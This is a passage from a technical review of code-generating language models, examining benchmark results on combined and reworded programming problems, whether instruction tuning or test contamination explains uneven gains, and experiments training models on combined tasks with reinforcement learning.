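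*SWE-CHAIN* does show how much the description matters. On one pytest chain, Claude Opus 4.7 received either a bare statement of each problem or a version that also explained the expected behaviour and what should stay the same. The fuller version raised its score on new behaviour only from 62.6% to 66.1%, but the model broke about one old test for every seven new tests it passed, compared with about twelve for every new test passed with the bare statements. This is a single chain, and a few mistakes probably broke many tests at once, but GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern.

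### Finding and fixing bugs that nobody has reported

In *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 30 November 2026), an agent receives a whole project without any bug reports and has to find and fix as many bugs as it can. The set covers 4,068 known bugs in 100 projects and 22 programming languages. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of them.

That score mainly reflects how hard it is to find the specific bugs the developers later fixed. On a subset of 20 projects with 684 bugs, Sol's score rose from 4.8% to 75.3% when it received the original bug reports. The overall score is therefore not evidence that combining repairs is hard.

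Lieret and colleagues also ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of combining problems. They gave agents the bug reports and the exact lines the developers had changed, then asked them to fix either all of a project's bugs in one run or each bug in a separate run. Sol fixed 78.1% of the bugs in one run and 87.3% in separate runs. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 43.8% in one run and 82.9% in separate runs, so it could evidently repair most of the bugs, but not in one long session.

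Two features of the evaluation favour separate runs. A run ends after 1,000 steps or 12 hours, and a project in this subset has 34 bugs on average, so an agent that fixes them together has much less of both for each bug. A bug counts as fixed only if the project's original tests still pass, so one broken test can discount every repair in a combined run but only one in a separate run. If each repair independently had a 1% chance of breaking an original test, 34 repairs would break at least one 29% of the time. Scoring the bug-specific tests and the original tests separately would show how much this rule affects the results.

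The logs of the main test contain more direct signs of interference. In 42 runs by four models, the agent lost at least one successful repair after a later edit, and 19 runs ended with fewer bugs fixed than at their best point. Some of these losses may come from the rule about the original tests, but even then a later change undid earlier progress. An agent could limit such losses by saving its work after each repair and rerunning the tests for earlier repairs before continuing.

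## Judging whether instruction tuning is the cause

Testing whether instruction tuning makes code models brittle requires comparing a tuned model with its base model. If tuning does damage, the tuned model should score lower than its base on reworded, combined or split problems. If tuning helps more with familiar problems than with unfamiliar ones, the tuned model should score higher on both, but with a larger gap between them than the base model shows. The published comparisons mostly show this uneven improvement and little damage, so a larger gap alone is not a reason to prefer the base model.

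### How much tuning helps

Xia and colleagues reported these average changes for the base and tuned models in EvoEval. The first three rows show changes from the HumanEval score, and the last shows changes from the score on the same problems without helper functions.

| Change to the problem | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer rewording | +0.5% | −3.4% |
| Shorter rewording | +2.1% | −4.0% |
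| One requirement changed (SUBTLE) | loss under 1% | −7.6% |
| Helper functions supplied | +122.0% | +60.4% |

This difference may not be due to tuning, because the two groups contain different models. EvoEval has about twice as many tuned models as base models, and many of the tuned ones, such as GPT-4, have no public base version. The four DeepSeek Coder pairs allow a direct comparison of base and tuned versions. Each cell gives the base model's score in percent, then the tuned model's.

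| Model | HumanEval | SUBTLE | COMBINE | TOOL_USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 29.9, 63.4 | 27, 53 | 0, 9 | 40, 39 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 45.1, 74.4 | 47, 61 | 5, 18 | 55, 51 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.5 7B | 42.1, 68.9 | 43, 66 | 4, 24 | 54, 60 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 50.6, 78.0 | 47, 67 | 11, 31 | 63, 66 |

Instruction tuning greatly improved all four models on changed requirements and on combined problems. It made little difference only on TOOL_USE, where the prompt contains working helper functions.

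Yu and colleagues compared more pairs on HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro and concluded that tuning only marginally improves performance on these combined problems. The table shows each model's gain from tuning in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | MBPP | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | +26.8 | −3.7 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | +29.2 | +20.1 | +4.7 | +6.6 |
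| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | +26.8 | +11.0 | +6.6 | +3.4 |
| OpenCoder 8B | +17.0 | +20.1 | −0.8 | +5.5 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | +31.7 | +17.1 | +3.2 | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | +26.8 | +8.5 | +7.2 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | +23.2 | +7.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 |
| Average | +25.9 | +11.5 | +3.9 | +3.0 |

The smallest model is the only one that got worse at combined problems. That decline is probably real, since it also appears on BigCodeBench-Lite Pro and remains when the prompt includes a worked example. But it does not extend to all small models. After tuning, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 25.0% to 45.7% on HumanEval Pro and from 36.5% to 53.7% on MBPP Pro.

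Tuning also seems to make models more reliable without greatly extending what they can solve. With one sampled answer per problem, the tuned models in six of these pairs scored an average of 12.6 points higher than their base models on HumanEval Pro. With ten answers, the gap shrank to about 7 points. On MBPP Pro, it shrank from 3.8 points to 1.1, and the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B ended up slightly ahead of the tuned one.

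### Four explanations for the uneven gains

Tuning could help unevenly for several reasons, and more than one may apply. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tuned model recalls memorised test problems | It loses more than its base when old problems change, but not when new ones do |
| The tuning data consists of self-contained functions | Models tuned on tasks with several connected functions lose less |
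| Models match familiar patterns instead of combining solutions | Base and tuned models both fail on unusual combinations and succeed on common ones |
| The difference comes from the measurement | It shrinks when both models get the same prompts and their scores are compared on the same problems |

Measurement is the place to start, because there is no need to explain a difference that disappears under a fairer comparison.

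### How much is due to measurement

Helper functions raised EvoEval scores by a reported 122% for base models and 60% for tuned ones, but a relative gain looks larger for a model that starts low. The published scores with helpers average about 45% for base models and 51% for tuned ones, which imply starting scores near 20% and 32%. The helpers therefore added about 25 points for base models and 19 for tuned ones, a much smaller difference than between the relative gains. As a share of the problems the models had been failing, the gains are almost the same, at about 31% and 28%.

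The near-equal scores of the DeepSeek pairs on TOOL_USE still need explaining. Xia and colleagues blame tuning data made up of self-contained code, which gives a model no practice in using existing functions. The answer format could also matter. A base model continues the file, so the helper functions are already in its program. A tuned model writes a complete answer and may leave them out. Its program will then crash if it calls one, unless the grader adds them back. The number of undefined-name errors would show how often this happens.

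The SUBTLE losses are relative to scores on all of HumanEval, but the 100 seed problems were easier, with an average score about 1.25 times as high. A model that solves more than 80% of HumanEval cannot score 1.25 times as high on the seeds, so the weaker models, which include most of the base models, must have improved proportionally more on them.

Suppose a base model solves 40% of HumanEval, 52% of the seeds and 40% of SUBTLE. Its true loss, measured from the seeds, is 23%, although comparing SUBTLE with HumanEval shows no loss. If a tuned model solves 75% of HumanEval, 88% of the seeds and 69% of SUBTLE, its true loss is 22%, but the comparison with HumanEval shows a loss of only 8%. These scores are invented, but they are consistent with the published averages, so the true losses of base and tuned models could be about equal.

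Comparing models with similar HumanEval scores reduces this problem. CodeLlama 70B, the strongest base model in EvoEval, fell from 60.4% on HumanEval to 49% on SUBTLE, a relative loss of 19%. Three tuned models that scored between 61% and 64% on HumanEval lost between 11% and 16%. Among models that scored near 50% on HumanEval, three base models lost an average of about 7% and three tuned ones about 9%. These are too few models for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to think that tuned models are more sensitive to changed requirements than equally strong base models.

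The results on faithful rewordings are harder to dismiss, because they cover the same 164 problems before and after rewording. Almost all the tuned models lost accuracy, but the effect is small. The tuned models average about 62% on HumanEval, so a relative loss of 3.4% to 4.0% is about four problems per model. The base models' average gains were between zero and two problems.

If a few reworded descriptions omit a detail that matters in a difficult case, most tuned models will start failing the same few problems, which weaker base models probably failed even in the original wording. The tuned models' results are therefore not independent, so the decline in nearly all of them is weaker evidence that instruction tuning is the cause than it seems. A tester could rule out this explanation by looking only at problems that both versions of a model solve reliably in their original wording.

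EvoEval also prompts base and tuned models differently. A base model receives only the start of the function and continues it, while a tuned model receives a request in the format its developer recommends. This difference alone cannot explain why a model loses accuracy after a rewording, because each model's format stays the same. It could still matter if one format makes a model depend more on the docstring's exact wording.

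### HumanEval is the odd one out

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, tuning raised scores by 25.9 points on HumanEval and by no more than 11.5 on any of the other three sets. The average gain was almost the same on MBPP, which has single problems, as on MBPP Pro, which has combined ones. The models had more room to improve on MBPP Pro, so an equal gain is a somewhat weaker result there. Even so, HumanEval is clearly the exception, and its large gain needs explaining more than the small gains on combined problems do.

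The base models' HumanEval scores may be too low. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 65.9% on HumanEval, but it solved 67.1% of HumanEval Pro when the prompt included a worked example. Each HumanEval Pro problem includes a HumanEval problem, so a model that solves the combined problem can usually solve the original too. The worked example or the fuller prompt must therefore have brought out an ability that the plain HumanEval test missed. If so, some of the 26.8 points that tuning added to this model's HumanEval score came from getting it to answer properly rather than from new programming skill.

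A tuning experiment in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Chang, Ho and colleagues tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on increasing amounts of public data. The model scored 81.7% on HumanEval after about 3,750 examples, 5% of the first dataset. It scored 78.0% after all 75,000, and 81.7% again after a further 110,000 examples from a second dataset. Yu and colleagues give the untuned model's score as 61.6%, though with a different prompt. A small amount of tuning, or the change of prompt alone, apparently produced the whole gain.

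### Memorised test problems

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for HumanEval and MBPP solutions in two public collections of training data, the Pile and the Stack. They worked in three steps:

1. They slid a window over the training files and compared each stretch of text with a reference solution, counting how many characters would have to change.
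2. They kept the 500 closest matches for each problem and compared the structure of the code with a plagiarism detector, which ignores differences such as variable names.
3. They gave each match the higher of its two similarity scores and counted a solution as seen if the score was 100.

By this count, the Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval and 20.8% of MBPP, even though its creators had tried to remove both. The Pile contained solutions to 12.2% of HumanEval and 3.6% of MBPP.

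A higher score on problems seen in training is weak evidence that exposure helped, because common solutions may belong to easy problems. Riddell and colleagues used a second model as a control. StarCoderBase-15.5B, trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems whose solutions were in its training data and 33.8% of the others. CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on the Pile, solved only 11.5% of that first group, compared with 19.6% of MBPP overall. The first group was therefore not easier in general, and exposure to the solutions probably helped StarCoderBase.

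The control doesn't work for HumanEval because 16 of the 20 HumanEval solutions in the Pile were also in the Stack. The matching is imperfect too, since a program that counts numbers less than or equal to zero scored 100 as a match for one that counts positive numbers. And a model can be trained on a solution many times without learning when to use it. StarCoderBase failed to add up n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, although similar programs appeared at least ten times in its training data.

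Riddell and colleagues tested only base models in this study because the effect of tuned models' extra data would have been hard to measure. Their results therefore show that contamination can raise scores without any tuning. A tuned model and its base share the same early training, so if contamination explains a difference between them, either tuning made the solutions easier to recall or the tuning data contained them.

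Developers usually try to filter the tuning data. In *Magicoder*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) removed any example that contained a HumanEval or MBPP docstring or solution. This removed only nine examples from the first dataset that Chang and colleagues later used. Such a filter can miss paraphrases, but the first 3,750 examples would have had to contain a great many paraphrased HumanEval problems to explain a jump of 20 points. Tuning more likely helped the model use what it had already learned, which may include some memorised solutions.

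Existing data would allow a better test. Xia and colleagues published every program their models wrote, and Riddell and colleagues published their list of matches. If memorisation causes the losses on reworded problems, they should be concentrated among the 31 HumanEval problems with solutions in the Stack. The result would be rough with so few problems, but the test would require no new model runs.

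### What the tuning data contains

Many tuned code models learn from problems that another language model has written. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, introduced a method for code called Evol-Instruct, which makes existing problems harder:

1. It starts with about 20,000 simple coding instructions.
2. GPT-3.5 rewrites each one, for example by adding a requirement, replacing a common requirement with a rarer one, adding a reasoning step, including misleading code, or asking for a faster program. It also writes the answers.
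3. The researchers add the new problems to the old ones and tune the model on all of them.
4. They repeat the process until the model's score on a separate set of problems starts to fall.

The 20,000 simple starting instructions limit the variety of the rewritten problems, because another model generated them from only 21 hand-picked tasks. The rewriting also may not always make the problems harder. In *CodeEvo*, a 2025 paper that proposes a competing method, five people with programming experience rated the difficulty of such problems, and Evol-Instruct did not consistently raise it.

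Wei and colleagues developed OSS-Instruct to get more variety. They took between 1 and 15 consecutive lines from each of 80,000 open-source files and asked ChatGPT to invent a problem and solution inspired by each excerpt. A single line of shell script led to a program that writes an error file, and the opening of a Java class led to a banking system with several classes. So even in 2023, some tuning data went beyond small, isolated functions. The OSS-Instruct problems were also less similar in wording to HumanEval than the Evol-Instruct problems were.

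If the type of tuning data matters, models tuned on different data should fail in different ways. Xia and colleagues point to WizardCoder-1.1, tuned with Evol-Instruct, and Phind-CodeLlama-2, tuned on what they describe as high-quality programming problems. The two have similar HumanEval scores, 73.8% and 70.7%. WizardCoder solved 48 of EvoEval's 100 DIFFICULT problems and Phind solved 22, but Phind solved 25 of the COMBINE problems and WizardCoder solved 20.

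This is weak evidence about combining. A difference of five problems could easily be luck. The two models also started from different base models.

WizardCoder has a large lead on DIFFICULT because it was trained on the same kind of rewriting. To make the DIFFICULT problems, Xia and colleagues told GPT-4 to add requirements, replace common requirements with less common ones, or add reasoning steps. Luo and colleagues used almost the same instructions to make WizardCoder's training data. But this training did not make WizardCoder noticeably better at handling changed requirements. On SUBTLE, WizardCoder and Phind both scored about 11% below their HumanEval results.

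Models with the same base allow a cleaner comparison. Wei and colleagues made Magicoder-S-DS by tuning DeepSeek Coder 6.7B on OSS-Instruct and then on Evol-Instruct data. In EvoEval, it solved 61 of the TOOL_USE problems, compared with 51 for DeepSeek's own tuned version and 55 for the untuned base. This suggests that tuning need not make a model worse at using existing functions. But the two tuned models did about equally well on combined problems. Magicoder-S-DS solved 21 COMBINE problems and scored 54.3% on HumanEval Pro, compared with 18 and 55.5% for DeepSeek's version.

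The 2026 experiment with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gives stronger evidence that the tuning data matters. Chang and colleagues measured the model at 12 points while tuning it on OSS-Instruct and then Evol-Instruct data. They also tested Qwen's own tuned version. BigCodeBench-Complete requires the model to finish functions that use several software libraries, and ClassEval-Completion requires it to write one missing method of a class.

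| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | BigCodeBench-Complete | ClassEval-Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 35.9% |
| After OSS-Instruct | 38.2% | 59.3% |
| After OSS-Instruct and Evol-Instruct | 27.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen's own tuned version | 46.5% | 58.3% |

Starting from the same base model, one tuning recipe raised the BigCodeBench-Complete score by 7 points and another lowered it by 12. The effect of instruction tuning therefore depends on the data and training method. The improvement on ClassEval-Completion, where the prompt includes the rest of the class, also shows that tuning does not generally prevent a model from working with existing code.

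Part of the decline on BigCodeBench-Complete may come from the prompt format. When the final model received the BigCodeBench tasks as instructions in a chat, it scored 33.3%, only 3 points less than at the first measurement. Tuning may have hurt the model's ability to continue a file more than its ability to program. Scores also varied during training. On one set of missing-code problems, the score rose from 37.4% at one measurement to 48.2% at the next. Small differences are therefore not reliable evidence without several training runs per setting.

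### Where tuning does seem to do damage

The clearest losses are in infilling, where a model is given the code before and after a gap and has to fill it in. On SAFIM, a set of 17,720 such problems, DeepSeek-Coder 33B's score fell from 64.3% to 11.0% after tuning, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's fell from 69.7% to 57.4%. Chang and colleagues gave the base and tuned models the same infilling prompt, so different prompts cannot explain these drops.

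But many of the tuned models' failures came from writing too much code. In a sample of 50 failed SAFIM answers from each version of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, extra or redundant code caused 58% of the tuned model's failures and 10% of the base model's. A tuned model may write the right lines and then repeat code that already follows the gap. This is a defect for someone using an autocomplete tool, but it doesn't mean the model has lost the ability to write the missing part.

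Cleaning up the answers may also affect the results. In the main results, tuning cut DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's score on the HumanEval infilling problems from 67.8% to 47.0%. But in the problem-by-problem comparison, the tuned model did better than its base, solving 81 problems that the base failed and failing 37 that the base solved. These results cannot both come from the same set of graded answers. The SAFIM results do not have this inconsistency.

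### Familiar patterns

In their 2023 paper *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues offered a broader explanation of failures on combined problems. They studied tasks such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles, and argued that models often match parts of a problem to calculations seen in training instead of applying a general method. If so, a model can solve one long calculation but fail on another of the same length because its parts are less familiar.

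Xia and colleagues suggest something similar, that models recall whole solutions. This could explain why a model that can count vowels and list planets fails to do both in one function. However, a base model should have the same difficulty, since it learned from the same code. To explain why tuning helps less with combined problems, we also have to assume that the tuning data contained few combinations, and the explanation is then hard to distinguish from the one about self-contained functions.

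A tester could still look for pattern matching directly by comparing common combinations of tasks with rare ones. For example, real programs often sort a list and remove duplicates together, but rarely count vowels and order planets together. If a model reliably solves each of the four parts alone, and the logic joining the parts is equally simple in both pairs, a much lower score on the rare pair would support the pattern-matching explanation.

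### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published study appears to compare base and tuned versions of late-2026 models on reworded, combined and split problems. Newer base models would also be less suitable for such a test, because developers often include some examples of requests and answers in their early training. An open base model with public training data would be a better choice, because researchers can search the data for test solutions.

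The experiment could then work as follows:

1. Tune three copies of the base model on the same number of examples. The first copy gets self-contained functions, and the second gets tasks in which functions call one another. The third gets the same data as the first plus some of the test problems, leaked on purpose.
2. Repeat each tuning run several times from different random starting points.
3. Test the base model and all the copies on old and newly written problems, along with reworded, combined and split versions of each. The combined problems should include both common and rare pairings.
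4. Give every model the same two prompt formats, a file to continue and a written request. Include a worked example so that the base model also knows what form the answer should take.
5. Use only seed problems that the models being compared solve reliably, and retest the seeds with fresh attempts.

The main measure is how much more the tuned model loses than its base:

extra loss = (tuned score on seeds − tuned score on variants) − (base score on seeds − base score on variants)

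If the extra loss disappears under these conditions, the earlier differences came from measurement. If it appears mainly in the third copy and only on leaked problems, memorisation can cause it. If the first copy has a large extra loss on combined problems and the second does not, the content of the tuning data is the cause. If every model, including the base, does much worse on rare pairings than on common ones, pattern matching is the likely cause.

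HumanEval's 164 problems are too few to detect a small extra loss from instruction tuning. Suppose rewording changes the result on 10% of problems for each model, in either direction. A tester would then need about 1,000 problems, with one answer each, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra loss of four points. Several answers per problem would reduce that number by averaging out some of the random changes. With 164 problems, a tester could reliably detect only an extra loss of about ten points or more, which is far larger than the difference EvoEval reported for rewording.

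## Training models to handle combined problems

Single problems are easier to write and check than combined ones, so developers would save a lot of work if a model could learn single skills and then combine them without further training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that small models mostly can't do this. Training on combined tasks works better, though it is often unclear whether the model learns to combine skills or benefits from harder practice. Most of these experiments use puzzles, text strings or mathematics, and few use code.

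### Single skills or combined tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They represent a task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow between two nodes means that the second step needs the result of the first. This gives three levels of difficulty:

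| Level | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One skill repeated in a chain | Insert several items into a list, one after another |
| 2 | Several skills in a chain | Mix insertions and deletions |
| 3 | Branches that merge | Split a list in half, summarise each half, then merge the summaries |

The tasks are puzzles about data structures. The model works out the result itself instead of writing a program. For example, with positions counted from zero, it might start with the list [1, 2, 3], insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. The answer is [2, 5, 4, 3].

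At the third level, the model builds a segment tree, which stores facts about each part of a list, such as the largest sum of consecutive numbers. In the list 3, −1, 4, −5, the largest sum is 3 in the left half and 4 in the right half. But the largest sum overall is 3 − 1 + 4 = 6, which spans both halves, so the model has to combine information from each.

He and colleagues used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on either single operations or combined tasks. Both kinds of training ran for the same number of steps and rewarded only a correct final answer. The training problems ranged in size from 5 to 10, and the test problems went up to 30. Size is the number of items in the data structure and, in the chains, also the number of operations.

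Training on combined tasks improved or preserved performance on single operations, but training on single operations hardly helped with combined tasks. Single-operation training produced a small gain on chains of repeated insertions. It produced little or no gain on chains of mixed insertions and deletions, including for OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On segment trees, the copy trained on single steps got nearly all of those steps right, but its accuracy on whole trees quickly fell to almost zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with list size.

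He and colleagues found the same pattern in a small test closer to programming, where the model had to call Python functions to fulfil a request. Training on 300 requests that needed one call did not prepare it well for requests that needed several. Many of the combined requests were for separate pieces of information, such as the weather in several cities, so the model did not have to pass results from one call to the next.

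Combined training did not make up for missing skills either. A model trained on ordinary search trees improved only slightly on a two-dimensional version that requires a new way of splitting the data.

### Why good single steps may not be enough

He and colleagues explain the result in two parts. Errors accumulate because each step is another chance to fail. Later steps also start from states that single-step training may rarely or never have included, so the model may be less accurate there. One formula covers both:

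chance of failing the combined task ≤ C × e

The error rate on single-step training problems is e. For each situation that can arise, the average number of times it occurs in a combined task is divided by its share of the training problems, and C is the largest result. If ten different situations each occur once, C is 10 when training covers them equally and at least 100 when one of them makes up only 1% of the training problems.

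A model with a low error rate on single steps can still fail every complete task. Suppose the task is to insert the numbers 1 to 10 into an empty list, in order. A model that handles the first nine insertions but always gets the tenth wrong has a 10% error rate on single steps but never completes the task. Under the independence baseline, its expected success rate would be 35%.

The formula doesn't account for branches, where several steps are possible and the model has to choose which to do next. Single-step training never includes that choice, so even a perfect score on single steps doesn't guarantee that the model can complete the whole task.

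Transfer from combined tasks to single-step tasks is easier to explain than the reverse, because the first step of a combined task is itself a single-step task. If a mistake in that step always ruins the result, a model that does well on combined tasks must also do well on their first steps.

This theory explains how training on single skills can fail without proving that it must. A model that learned a general method for inserting an item would apply it equally well in unfamiliar states. A model that writes out its reasoning can also notice and fix an early mistake, which weakens the explanation for transfer in the other direction.

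### Practice at combining, or just harder practice?

The way the models learn suggests another explanation. He and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model answers each problem several times and each answer is scored relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, there is no difference between them to learn from. On segment trees, the models were already close to perfect on single steps. With a success rate of 98% and five answers per problem, all five answers would be right on about 90% of the problems, and the model would learn nothing from those.

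A combined example also gives more practice, because a chain of ten operations uses the skills ten times. Training for the same number of steps therefore favoured the combined tasks. A fairer comparison would match the number of operations and include single-operation problems hard enough to have the same success rate as the combined ones.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, started from this shortage of useful problems, but in mathematics. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems, the share on which every answer was correct passed 50% within 50 steps and settled at about 75%. Only about 3,000 problems were then still useful. They made easy problems harder by joining them:

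1. Take a problem with a numerical answer, such as finding the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. Call the answer, 7, X.
2. Replace a number in a second problem with a variable. If the number is 1, call it Y.
3. Add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X". The second problem keeps its original answer, but the model now has to solve the first problem to find it.

The table shows average scores in percent on four tests of ordinary mathematics problems. The scores in the third column come from training on the same number of problems as in the second, and those in the last column come from training on the full set of about 199,000 combined problems.

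| Base model | Original problems | Same number of combined problems | All combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1 | 21.6 | 23.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 30.4 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

Combined problems therefore helped even without a larger training set, though each contained two problems' worth of work. The largest model's gain is probably exaggerated. It scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model after training on the original problems, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The smallest model reached its best score, 26.3%, when training moved from single problems to pairs and then to groups of three.

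Xu and colleagues also report a case where ordinary training improved performance on combined problems. Reinforcement learning on normal mathematics problems raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 2.3 points on single problems and 6.6 points on pairs. If failures on the two problems in a pair were independent, the improvement on single problems would add less than five points on pairs.

This doesn't necessarily contradict He and colleagues, because a single mathematics problem takes several dependent steps, while inserting a number into a list takes one. Repairing a single bug also involves several skills, including finding the fault, editing the code and running the tests. Training on single bugs might therefore carry over better than training on single list operations.

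### Training on CodeWalk's combined bugs

Fang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that had done poorly on CodeWalk. They used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. The model tried each task eight times, and they kept at most one success per task for training. They trained first on single bugs, then added pairs, then triples. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on projects not used in training, with the independence baseline in brackets.

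| Training so far | One bug | Two bugs | Three bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 18.3 (20) | 7.4 (9) |
| Single bugs | 63.4 | 42.7 (40) | 8.7 (25) |
| Single bugs and pairs | 65.0 | 46.3 (42) | 11.5 (27) |
| Single bugs, pairs and triples | 66.9 | 52.4 (45) | 12.5 (30) |

Training on single bugs more than doubled the success rate on pairs, about as much as the improvement on single bugs would predict. So the model did not need combined examples to improve on pairs. On triples it hardly improved, although the expected rate rose from 9% to 25%. This may be partly because each attempt was limited to 60 steps or 30 minutes, regardless of the number of bugs.

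Adding pairs and triples to the training raised the success rate on pairs by another 9.7 points and on triples by 3.8. Fang and colleagues conclude that combined tasks have value beyond single ones, but more training could also explain the gain. Each stage trained the previous model further on a larger pool of tasks, so the final model had seen more examples and gone through two more rounds of training. No comparison model received the same amount of extra training on single bugs.

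The model also kept improving on single bugs, from 63.4% to 66.9%. If that were the only change, and success on combined tasks grew as the independence baseline does, the scores would have risen to about 47.5% on pairs and 10.2% on triples. That would account for roughly half of the extra gain. The rest may come from practice at combining repairs or from chance. The validation set has 53 tasks, so the extra gain on triples amounts to at most about two tasks, and Fang and colleagues report only one training run.

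The other training task was judging whether two programs are equivalent. Training on single pairs of methods produced most of the gain, raising the score on chains of three from 38.9% to 53.8%. Adding longer chains raised it only to 56.3%. Even that is not much better than guessing if half the program pairs are equivalent, as in the main benchmark. The model may mostly have learned to answer before it ran out of steps.

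### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The training method may also have limited CodeWalk's gains. In an experiment with artificial rules for rewriting symbols, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* found that rejection-sampling fine-tuning helped early on but then levelled off, while a model trained with reinforcement learning went on to solve problems that the original model rarely solved. One difference is that reinforcement learning also uses failed attempts, which rejection sampling discards.

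He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised tuning on worked solutions to their insertion and deletion puzzles. The supervised model did well on the sizes it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, while the reinforcement-learning model's performance dropped less. The worked solutions all followed fixed templates, so more varied ones might have narrowed the gap.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found smaller differences between supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. The SCAN test asks a model to translate commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. When the test sequences were longer than those in training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 11.9% after supervised tuning and 18.5% after reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward. On COGS, which asks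 a model to turn sentences into logical formulas, the scores were 81.1% and 83.9%. The supervised models tended to fall back on combinations that were common in training. But reinforcement learning made little difference when a model could give many answers to each problem, so it mainly made the first answer more likely to be correct.

### Can reinforcement learning teach combination from scratch?

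Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that models can gain new skills in reinforcement learning by composing ones they already have. They tested this by having a model predict what functions do to a text string. For example, if g writes a string twice and f reverses it, then f(g("ab")) is "baba". The model first learned the single functions by imitating correct answers, then practised with reinforcement learning. The team's data on Hugging Face includes 500,000 training problems with single functions, another 500,000 with two functions, and tests with up to eight.

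*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less optimistic result with chains of calculations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains. Without those two-part chains, it didn't help at all, even though the model could do each part separately.

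The two results may be compatible. Reinforcement learning only works if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model that has never combined two steps may succeed by chance on a pair but almost never on a chain of four. Yuan and colleagues included pairs in the reinforcement learning, while *Select and Improve* began with three parts. A developer could therefore start with pairs, or include a few worked examples of combinations, before moving to longer tasks.

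*OMEGA* (2025) also found, in mathematics, that training models on skills separately was not enough to make them combine those skills. After reinforcement learning on two skills, models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one of them, but usually failed when a problem needed both.

A model that can combine a few steps may also be able to form combinations it has not practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player has to reach a target number by using each given number once. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers and were tested on larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer in 32 attempts for 98% of the puzzles with four numbers, 75% with five and 45%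 with six.

Park and colleagues also removed every training puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including the four-number versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use these patterns. The untrained model could already write such expressions, but very rarely did so for puzzles that called for them. Training therefore seems to have taught the model when to use these patterns.

The shape of the solution mattered as well as its length. In four-number puzzles where division came last, the same small model was right 88% of the time when it used an expression with two equal halves, such as (A + B)/(C + D). Accuracy fell to 77% when the complicated part came first and 61% when it came second, as in A/(B − C/D). A model writes from left to right, so in the last case it has to write the division before the part in brackets. The gap was smaller for the largest model, which scored 91%,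 83% and 80%.

Countdown puzzles always involve several operations, so this experiment can't show whether practicing single operations teaches models to combine skills. It does suggest that a training set should vary the structure of combined tasks as well as their length.

### Harder programming problems as training data

*BenchEvolver* provides evidence from actual code, although its problems are harder versions of existing ones, not combinations. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b create new versions of problems it had solved in all five attempts, and kept only the new versions it solved sometimes but less often. They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning on the original problems, the new ones or both.

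| Training problems | LiveCodeBench v6, hard | LiveCodeBench-Pro, easy | Separate set of harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 64.6% | 30.5% |
| 880 original | 45.1% | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| 586 new | 47.6% | 71.8% | 38.2% |
| All 1,466 | 48.7% | 72.9% | 37.3% |

The new problems worked better for training than the originals, even though there were fewer of them. They were useful partly because their difficulty suited the model, while many of the originals were too easy to teach it anything.

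The differences are small, however. The test sets have 80, 96 and 35 problems, so the advantage over training on the originals is between one and three problems. The researchers also report the best score reached at any point during training, averaged over two runs. Choosing that point using the test results inflates all the scores, and it may inflate some more than others. Using a separate validation set to choose would avoid this.

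### Training against rewording

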